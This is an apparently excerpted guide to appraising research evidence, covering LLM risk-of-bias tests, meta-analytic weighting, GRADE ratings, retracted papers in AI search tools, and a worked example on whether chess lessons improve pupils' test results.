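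Gandhi and colleagues, who appraised the 50 trials, also gave them to OpenAI's ChatGPT o3 in April and May 2025. They uploaded each full paper in a new chat, with detailed instructions based on RoB 2. They then compared the ratings from the model, their own panel, and the published reviews that had included the trials. The kappas in the table count close but non-identical ratings as partial agreement.

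| Who is compared | Same overall rating | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the panel with one another | 70% | 0.56 |
| The panel and the published reviews | 54% | 0.36 |
| ChatGPT o3 and the panel | 46% | 0.23 |
| ChatGPT o3 and the published reviews | 36% | 0.14 |

People also disagreed a good deal. For example, a 2020 trial by Dobkin was rated "some concerns" in the published review because of how it measured its outcome, but the panel rated it high risk because of missing data. ChatGPT o3 rated it low risk in all five domains.

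The model was stricter overall, rating 17 trials as high risk, compared with 11 for the panel and 6 for the published reviews. Its differences from the panel in individual domains were not statistically significant. Only 5 of its 17 were among the panel's 11, so someone who used the model to exclude high-risk trials would have discarded 12 that the panel did not rate high risk and kept 6 that it did.

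A larger test found even lower agreement. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' ratings with published human ratings, following a preregistered plan. On 100 trials rated with RoB 2, kappa ranged from 0.06 for ChatGPT o3 to 0.13 for Gemini Flash 2.0. On another 100 trials rated with the older version of the tool, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.39. These kappas count near misses as full disagreements, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

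Nyrhi and colleagues note that trained people typically reach an agreement of only 0.15 to 0.20 with RoB 2, so the models were not far below the human level. But that is a poor standard for a tool that works unsupervised. The models were also inconsistent. When a second researcher repeated the RoB 2 assessments in new sessions, each model's agreement with its own earlier ratings was only 0.34 to 0.52. Gemini, which had the highest agreement with people, identified just 5% of the trials that the published reviews rated high risk. ChatGPT o3 identified 55%, but only 38% of the trials it called high risk had that rating in the reviews.

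The models also failed to find the trials' public protocols, even after correctly identifying the registration numbers. A reviewer needs the protocol to judge whether the authors reported results selectively. When the researchers used the human rating for that domain wherever a protocol was unavailable, ChatGPT's overall kappa stayed at about 0.05. They attributed most of the disagreement to overly strict ratings.

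Other tests suggest that models do better when the criteria depend on facts stated in the paper. *Can AI assess literature like experts?* compared two models with human reviewers on four instruments and found the closest agreement on PEDro and CASP, checklists with well-defined decision rules. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* tested the model on RoB 2 and found that it agreed with people on the randomisation domain about as well as people agreed with each other. The model's overall agreement with people was better than some published figures for pairs of human reviewers, but below the best, which are around 80%.

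All of these models are old by now, because publication is slow. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, September 2026) reported on work done between December 2024 and February 2025. Current models may well judge trials better, but their measured agreement with human ratings will still be limited, because those ratings differ. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, for example, found significant differences between Cochrane's ratings and those of three experienced reviewers.

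For now, a model is most useful as a second reader. The user can ask it for a rating and a supporting quotation in each domain, look up the protocol separately, and check that the overall rating follows from the five domain ratings. Models can get even that last step wrong. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) includes a task that tests this step separately by giving models the domain ratings and asking for the overall one.

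### Weighting results by their precision

Once reviewers have appraised the trials, they can combine the results. The standard method is *inverse-variance weighting*, which weights each study by 1 divided by the variance of its effect size (the square of the standard error). When the two groups in a study are equal in size, this variance is roughly 2 divided by the size of one group. Three invented chess trials show the calculation.

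| Trial | Pupils | Effect size | Variance | Weight | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 12.5 | 5% |
| B | 200 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 50 | 19% |
| C | 800 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 200 | 76% |

The pooled effect is the sum of each weight times its effect, divided by the total weight:

(12.5 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.30 + 200 × 0.10) ÷ 262.5 = 0.16

The standard error of the pooled effect is 1 ÷ √262.5 = 0.06, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.28. Trials A and B have statistically significant results and trial C does not, so a tool that labeled them by significance would show 67% yes. A simple average of the effects would be 0.33, twice the pooled figure.

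This calculation assumes that chess has the same true effect in all three trials. A *random-effects* model allows the effect to vary, for example because some schools have better chess teachers. It adds an estimate of that variation to each trial's variance, which makes the weights more equal. With one commonly used estimate, trial C's share of the weight falls to 53%, the pooled effect rises to 0.24, and the interval widens to run from just above zero to 0.47. With only three trials, the estimate of the variation is very rough, so reporting both results would be sensible.

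Neither version accounts for bias. Trial C would still have the largest weight even if it had lost many of its weaker pupils. Reviewers therefore often repeat a meta-analysis without the high-risk trials and report whether the result changes. Here, pooling only A and B more than doubles the effect, to 0.36, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.61.

### From a pooled effect to a GRADE rating

GRADE rates how much confidence the whole body of evidence on one outcome deserves. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons:

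- risk of bias in the studies
- inconsistency, when results differ without a good explanation
- indirectness, when the people, treatment or outcome differ from those in the question
- imprecision, when the confidence interval includes effects that would lead to different decisions
- publication bias

The three chess trials start with a high rating. If trial C, which has 76% of the weight, had a serious problem with missing data, reviewers would probably lower the rating to moderate. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, the pooled interval runs from about 0.6 to 4.2 points. A school that wants a gain of at least 3 points couldn't tell from this interval whether to offer the lessons, so reviewers could lower the rating to low for imprecision. A stricter reviewer could lower it again because the smaller trials found larger effects, which might reflect unpublished results or real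 differences between schools.

Three things can raise the rating, mainly for observational studies: a very large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, or likely biases that would all make the effect look smaller. For example, nobody has randomly assigned people to decades of smoking, so the evidence linking it to lung cancer in people is observational. It still deserves far more confidence than its starting rating, because heavy smokers have many times the risk of non-smokers and the risk rises with the number of cigarettes.

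Some vendors now advertise automated pooling and GRADE ratings. The tests by Gandhi's and Nyrhi's teams don't validate these products, because they used general chatbots and examined only risk of bias, one of the five reasons for lowering a rating. Pooling also needs accurate numbers. If the chess group in trial A scored 9 points higher, with a standard deviation of 15 and a standard error of 3 in each group, the effect size would be 0.6. Software that used the standard error in place of the standard deviation would calculate 3.0. Before relying on an automated rating, a reader should ask for the numbers that went into it, the reason for each change of level, and a test by people outside the company.

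### Retracted papers

These tools should exclude retracted papers from their calculations, but they have often included them without warning. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked several tools questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging, and reported the results in *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025). Consensus cited 18 of the papers and Elicit cited 5, and neither noted the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and the Retraction Watch database. When the magazine repeated the test in August, Consensus cited 5. Elicit told the magazine that it removes papers that OpenAlex flags as retracted and was still adding other sources of retraction data.

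*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Hammer, 2026) tested nine free tools on 15 other retracted papers between June and September 2025. Consensus included 6 of the 15 in overviews of their topics without a warning. It did not answer all five of the study's questions correctly for any of the 15 papers, while ChatGPT 5 did so for 8. One question was why the paper was retracted, which a search engine for papers may be unable to answer, so the 6 unflagged papers are more relevant to someone reading a meter. The test used the July version of Consensus, so it may not reflect the improvement that MIT Technology Review found in August.

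Whether users see a retraction warning can also depend on where they look. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a search for a breast cancer paper that its journal had retracted in May 2025. Consensus showed no warning but linked to the publisher's page, which had one. Elicit didn't mention the retraction in its summary, but every page of the PDF it offered was stamped as retracted.

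Asking a chatbot to judge a paper's quality is no substitute for checking whether the paper has been retracted or questioned. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, Mike Thelwall and colleagues submitted 217 retracted or otherwise questioned articles to ChatGPT, 30 times each. None of ChatGPT's 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or concerns, and it rated some of the retracted papers as high quality.

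Ordinary databases also fail to mark some retractions. Library Learning Space (2024) describes a study of 441 retracted public health papers, fewer than half of which were consistently marked as retracted across databases such as PubMed, Web of Science and Scopus. For a meter with 20 papers, the reader can look up each title in the Retraction Watch database and open the publisher's page, which may also show a correction or an "expression of concern" that a filter for retracted papers could miss.

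## Writing a statement of how settled the claim is

After checking the papers, the writer has to state how settled the claim is. On whether chess training improves children's academic performance, the best evidence supports a different statement from the one the Consensus Meter suggests.

### What the chess meter invites people to write

Tay's search put 7 of 17 papers under yes, 2 under possibly, 4 under mixed and 4 under no. Several summaries fit these counts without describing the evidence well. A writer who likes chess could report that most of the papers (9 of 17, or 53%) lean towards a benefit, or even that 13 of 17 (76%) showed some sign of one. A more cautious writer would probably call the research divided.

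The study designs give a reason to doubt the "yes" papers, since none were in the top tier and the top-tier studies were more negative. But this doesn't show what the better studies measured or how large the effects were. To find out, a writer has to look outside the meter for the best reviews and trials.

### A moderate effect with weak comparisons

*Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 24 studies, with 2,788 young people who learned chess and 2,433 who did not. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations overall, 0.38 for mathematics and 0.25 for reading. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.23 to 0.53 for mathematics and 0.13 to 0.37 for literacy, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the effects. Someone who read only these results would write that a meta-analysis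 has shown that chess improves school results.

Most of the studies compared the chess pupils with a *passive control group*, whose members carried on with school as usual. Children who start chess also get a new activity, an enthusiastic instructor and teachers who expect them to improve, and any of these could raise their marks. An *active control group* gets a different new activity, such as draughts, so if the chess pupils still improve more, chess itself is more likely to be the reason. None of the studies in *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* combined tests before and after the lessons, full random assignment and both kinds of control group.

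Sala and Gobet found that the type of control group made a large difference in two similar fields, studies of music lessons and studies of exercises meant to improve working memory (holding and using information for a short time). The table gives average effects in standard deviations.

| Training and what the researchers tested | Passive control group | Active control group |
|---|---|---|
| Music lessons, tested on other skills | 0.25 | 0.03 |
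| Working memory training, tested on other skills | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory training, tested on other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The bottom row shows that a real effect can survive the stricter comparison. Working memory training improved performance on similar memory tasks, whichever control group the researchers used. The benefits to less related skills almost disappeared.

For chess, only one study in the meta-analysis had an active control group, and its effect was 0.10. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?*, explain that this study tested visual and spatial skills, not mathematics, so it would be wrong to write that the benefit of chess "falls to 0.10 with proper controls". The case against the 0.38 therefore rests partly on an analogy with music and memory training, which is a good analogy but doesn't measure the effect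 of chess.

Sala and Gobet then ran two experiments of their own in Italian schools, using active control groups. In one, 53 pupils had 25 hours of chess, 82 had the same amount of draughts and 98 had ordinary lessons. On a six-question mathematics test, the adjusted average scores were 1.64 for chess, 1.75 for draughts and 1.83 for ordinary lessons, and the differences were not statistically significant. The other experiment compared chess with Go, an Asian board game, and had only 52 pupils in three classes. Chess again showed no significant benefit.

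The design of both experiments weakens this evidence. The smaller one had only one class per group, so a good teacher could affect the results as much as a board game. In the larger one, the researchers assigned classes by convenience. Its test had six questions, and pupils averaged fewer than two correct answers, so it could easily miss a modest gain. Together, the experiments make a large benefit less likely but can't exclude a small one.

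A later review covered 45 studies with 12,705 participants in nineteen countries. Its mean effect was apparently 0.57 (the abstract prints "572"), with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 1.06. This result looks more favorable to chess, but the review also found low statistical power and signs of publication bias, and both problems were worse for academic results than for cognitive tests. Someone skimming a list of results could mistake the first part of its title, *Chess Instruction Improves Cognitive Abilities and Academic Performance*, for a conclusion, but the title continues "Real Effects or Wishful Thinking?"

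### The English school trial

The most informative single study is a randomised trial of 4,009 pupils at 100 schools in England, reported in *Chess in Schools* (Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues, 2016). Pupils in the chess group, aged 9 or 10, had up to 30 hours of lessons from experienced players during the 2013/14 school year. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Chess in Primary Schools*, schools were expected to drop subjects such as music or PE to make room.

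The researchers used the national tests that pupils took in June 2015, a year after the lessons ended. They found no evidence of a benefit in mathematics, reading or science, and none for pupils eligible for free school meals. In the journal version, *Does teaching children how to play cognitively demanding games improve their educational attainment?*, Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues (2017) contrast this with much of the earlier research and attribute the difference to limitations in the design of the earlier studies.

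Teachers in the trial were nevertheless very positive about what chess did for pupils' skills and behaviour, and half of the pupils liked the lessons a lot. The teachers may have noticed benefits that national tests don't measure, but a poll of them would have predicted the test results poorly.

Sala, Foley and Gobet raised two objections to the trial in *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills* (2017). Foley worked at Chess in Schools and Communities, the charity that delivered the lessons, although the three declared no commercial or financial conflict of interest. His job is a reason to examine the objections carefully, but one of them is strong.

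The strong argument is about timing. Earlier studies mostly tested children soon after their lessons, while the English trial tested them a year later. Both sets of results could therefore be right if chess produces a gain that fades. The trial can't rule this out because it didn't test children at the end of the lessons.

The other objection is that many pupils already scored near the top of the scale, so the tests had little room to show improvement. The average mathematics score was 70%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and about half of the pupils scored above 75%. An effect of 0.38 would be 7.6 points, and a pupil with 75% could still gain 25 points. High scores might reduce the measured benefit, but they could hardly hide all of it. Pupils eligible for free school meals tend to score lower in England, which leaves them more room to improve, and they showed no benefit either.

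The trial also had a passive control group, but this strengthens its result. If novelty and enthusiasm had raised marks for a year, the chess group should have done better even if chess itself did nothing. Sala and Gobet make this point in their paper on the Italian experiments, and write that the result "supports the hypothesis that far transfer is difficult". (*Far transfer* is the spread of a skill to a loosely related subject, such as from chess to mathematics.) Four months earlier, with Foley, they had written that the trial gave no clear evidence against the benefits of chess.

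A trial of this size could miss a small benefit. If 15% of the variation in marks lay between schools, the 3,865 pupils whom Sala and colleagues count in the two groups would provide only about as much information as 580 individually assigned pupils. The confidence interval would then extend about 0.16 on either side of the estimate, so an estimate near zero would rule out a lasting effect of 0.38 but not one of 0.10. "Little or no lasting benefit" is therefore a safer phrase than "no effect". This interval is only a planning calculation, and a writer should replace it with the one in the full report.

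### One trial, three descriptions

Newer trials haven't settled whether chess instruction produces short-term gains. Islam, Lee and Nicholas (2019), in *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Academic and Non-Cognitive Outcomes*, studied a chess course for primary pupils in Bangladesh. Mathematics scores improved, but the result became less conclusive after the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. They found no significant effect on other academic outcomes.

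Summaries of this trial disagree about its effect on mathematics scores. *Chess Training and Skills Development for Primary School Students in Bangladesh*, a summary from the poverty research centre J-PAL, calls the effect "unclear". A chess-education website's summary of the 2021 journal version by Islam and colleagues reports a positive effect and doesn't mention the correction. A tool could reasonably label the paper "possibly" or "mixed", but one that read only the website's summary would label it "yes".

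*Can Chess Improve Math Skills?*, a randomised trial from the United States presented at a conference in April 2026, covered 42 classrooms in four schools with many low-income pupils. The chess group had 32 weekly lessons that explicitly linked the game to patterns, geometry and graphing, the same topics the test covered. The overall effects fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06 to .08), though some groups of pupils improved significantly in particular topics.

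This trial is encouraging for people who want to teach mathematics through chess. But it tested chess and mathematics teaching together, so even a clear gain wouldn't have shown that chess was responsible. Answering the original question with "possibly" would overstate the evidence.

### The statement the evidence supports

A short statement for a school might read:

> Chess lessons in primary school probably do little or nothing to improve children's test results in the long run. In a randomised trial of about 4,000 English pupils, researchers found no evidence of better mathematics, reading or science results a year after up to 30 hours of lessons. Smaller studies found a moderate short-term gain in mathematics (0.38 standard deviations on average in a 2016 meta-analysis), but almost none of them compared chess with another new activity, so chess itself may not be the cause.

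This statement is more specific than "the research is divided" because it includes which evidence is stronger and why. It is also more cautious than Tay's conclusion that the evidence points to no causal effect. Tay's conclusion is reasonable given the direction of the evidence, but a short-lived benefit is still possible.

The statement doesn't mention the meter's result, and most readers won't need it. If the result has to appear, it should go at the end, for example: "A search in Consensus, reported in November 2025, labelled 17 papers: 7 yes, 2 possibly, 4 mixed and 4 no. These counts don't account for the papers' size or quality."

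The table lists what a statement of this kind should contain.

| Element | In the chess example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact claim | Lasting improvement in primary pupils' test results from up to 30 hours of lessons | Readers apply the answer to chess clubs, teenagers or intelligence |
| The best review or trial | The English trial and the 2016 meta-analysis | Readers can't check the conclusion or see what it rests on |
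| The effect size | 0.38 for mathematics in the short term | "Improves" could mean six points or half a point |
| The certainty, with a reason | "Probably", because the large trial had no test straight after the lessons | A cautious conclusion turns into a fact when someone repeats it |
| The search date | The writer's own, and the date of the review's last search | Nobody knows which later studies are missing |
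| What the tool's number counts | 17 labelled papers from one search | Readers take 41% as the share of experts who agree |

The date of the review can matter as much as the date of the writer's own search. The 2016 meta-analysis doesn't include the English trial, so a writer who relied on it alone would miss the most important study.

A writer can express certainty with a GRADE rating if a good review provides one for the same outcome. Otherwise, choosing a plain word such as "probably" and explaining it is better than making up a rating that sounds official.

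### Overclaiming and false balance

The chess literature also shows how a one-sided tally can lead people to overclaim. Before the English trial, most published studies seemed to favour chess. Suppose a tool had labelled 20 of the 24 studies in the meta-analysis "yes" (the 20 is invented), for a score of 83%. Adding the English trial as a "no" would have lowered the score only to 80%, although that trial had about three quarters as many pupils as the 24 studies combined.

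Anyone watching only the score would have concluded that little had changed. A sentence that names the best study changes completely when a better one appears, so it is safer for reporting on a field where most studies are small.

False balance is the opposite error, in which a few weak papers make a settled claim look disputed. It happens easily when a meter is based on a short list of papers, because the list is too small to represent a very small minority accurately. In the climate study by Cook and colleagues, about 2% of the abstracts that took a side rejected human causation. A random sample of 20 such abstracts would have about a one in three chance of containing at least one rejection. The meter would then show at least 5% opposition, more than twice the real share. If the user had phrased the question the way sceptics do, the share could be much larger.

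Presenting a minority view alongside the majority view can obscure how much experts agree. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many economists on a panel agreed and disagreed with various statements. Some participants also read comments from economists on both sides. The comments made it harder for them to distinguish the issues on which economists largely agreed from those on which they were divided, even though they had also seen the counts. An AI answer that cites one paper for a claim and one against it may well have a similar effect, even if it also gives the percentages.

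Describing what the opposing papers did, such as "two surveys of fewer than 100 people found no link," instead of writing "some researchers disagree," gives readers something to weigh. It also guards against dismissing a minority that is right, as the small "no" group in the chess meter may well be. A writer has to look at the opposing studies to judge whether including them creates false balance or reveals a serious problem with the majority view, and how much space they deserve.

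### A settled claim and an open one

The claim that infection with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* can cause stomach ulcers is settled. Doctors find the infection in many people with ulcers, and curing it usually stops the ulcers from coming back. Specialists argued about the claim in the early 1980s but no longer do.

The wording still matters. "Does *H. pylori* cause stomach ulcers?" could produce a mixed meter because painkillers such as aspirin and ibuprofen also cause ulcers. A tool might label a paper about those drugs "mixed" or "no", even though its authors accept that the bacterium causes ulcers too. Asking "Can *H. pylori* cause stomach ulcers?" removes most of the confusion.

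The cause of high-temperature superconductivity in cuprates is unsettled, since physicists still support several rival explanations. A good statement here names the main explanations and the evidence that distinguishes them, and leaves out percentages.

A claim can also be open because few people have studied it, which calls for different wording. The sentences in the table can serve as models. The example of a little-studied claim is invented.

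| State of the claim | When the wording fits | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Good evidence of different kinds agrees, and specialists no longer dispute the claim | "Infection with *H. pylori* can cause stomach ulcers." |
| Leaning one way | The best studies point in one direction, but an important gap remains | "Chess lessons probably do little or nothing to improve test results in the long run, but a short-term gain in mathematics is possible." |
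| Contested | Good evidence or well-informed specialists support more than one answer | "Physicists still disagree about why cuprates are superconductors at such high temperatures." |
| Little studied | Only a few studies have tested the claim directly | "In a search on 5 October 2026, we found two small studies of chess lessons for children with hearing loss, too few to show whether the lessons help." |

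The sentence about the settled claim omits "studies suggest" because such a phrase would make a well-established fact sound more doubtful than it is. The other sentences need their qualifications, which show what is missing or in dispute.

"There is no evidence" is best avoided because it can mean either that researchers looked carefully and found nothing, as in the English chess trial, or that nobody has looked. That trial justifies some confidence that chess lessons don't have a large lasting effect, whereas two small studies of children with hearing loss would justify almost no confidence, whatever they found.

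A meter score of 50% may come from 50 good papers on a long-running dispute or from six small ones that disagreed by chance, and the score doesn't show which. When there is no relevant research, a tool should give no answer, as Consensus did when Tay tested it with a question on which no literature existed. A writer who gets this result should report that the search found no studies, not that the claim is false.

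### When a chatbot writes the sentence

Increasingly, an AI assistant writes the statement and the user never sees the tool's own display. In February 2026 Research Solutions, scite's owner, launched Scite MCP, which lets assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot search scite directly. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to outside data. According to Gilbane's (2026) summary of the company's announcement, Scite MCP covers more than 250 million articles, book chapters, preprints and datasets. It also gives the assistant scite's citation labels.

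The company says this solves the difficulty language models have in telling well-supported findings from contested ones. The labels can help an assistant find passages where researchers disagree. But they apply to particular papers, not to the user's claim, so an assistant that added up the supporting citations for every chess paper it found would mix evidence for and against a benefit.

At launch, Scite MCP gave access only to open-access articles, though the company was talking to publishers about paywalled ones. In the chess example, this could bias an assistant's answer. Sala and Gobet's 2016 meta-analysis is free to read in a university repository, but the journal article on the English trial requires a subscription. An assistant might therefore have the full text of the meta-analysis, which found a favourable average, but only the abstract of the trial, the most important study on the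 other side, if it found the trial at all. The trial's funder also published a free report, but a search of journal articles could miss it.

The launch announcement is several months old, and the limit may have changed. Anyone using the connection should check what it covers now. In any case, an assistant that reports scite data should also tell the user:

- which paper the labels refer to, and how that paper's finding bears on the claim
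- how many citation statements are supporting, contrasting and mentioning, since a bare ratio hides the mentions
- whether the labels are scite's or the assistant's own
- which papers it read in full, which it read only as abstracts, and which it couldn't open
- the date of the search and the wording of its queries
- the passages behind any claim that researchers agree or disagree

A useful report, with invented numbers, might be: "Scite has 140 citation statements for this trial: 9 supporting, 2 contrasting and 129 mentioning. The trial found no lasting benefit from chess, so the 9 supporting statements count against the claim. I read the abstract but not the full article." A less useful report would be "82% of citations support this research". That figure is correct for the 11 supporting and contrasting statements, but a reader who asked whether chess improves test results would probably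 take it as a yes.

Users can put the list into their instructions, but the assistant may not follow it. In the Spanish plume study, NotebookLM did not follow the instruction about consensus. It is therefore worth searching an assistant's answer for words such as "consensus", "most studies", "proven" and "experts agree", and asking for the source of each one. If the source is a tally, the user can replace the phrase with the best study and its result.

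The same applies to a statement that someone else has copied from an assistant into a report or slide. Often only the percentage is left, without the list of papers, the labels or the search date. If nobody can recover these, it is safest to delete the percentage and search again, starting with the most recent systematic review.
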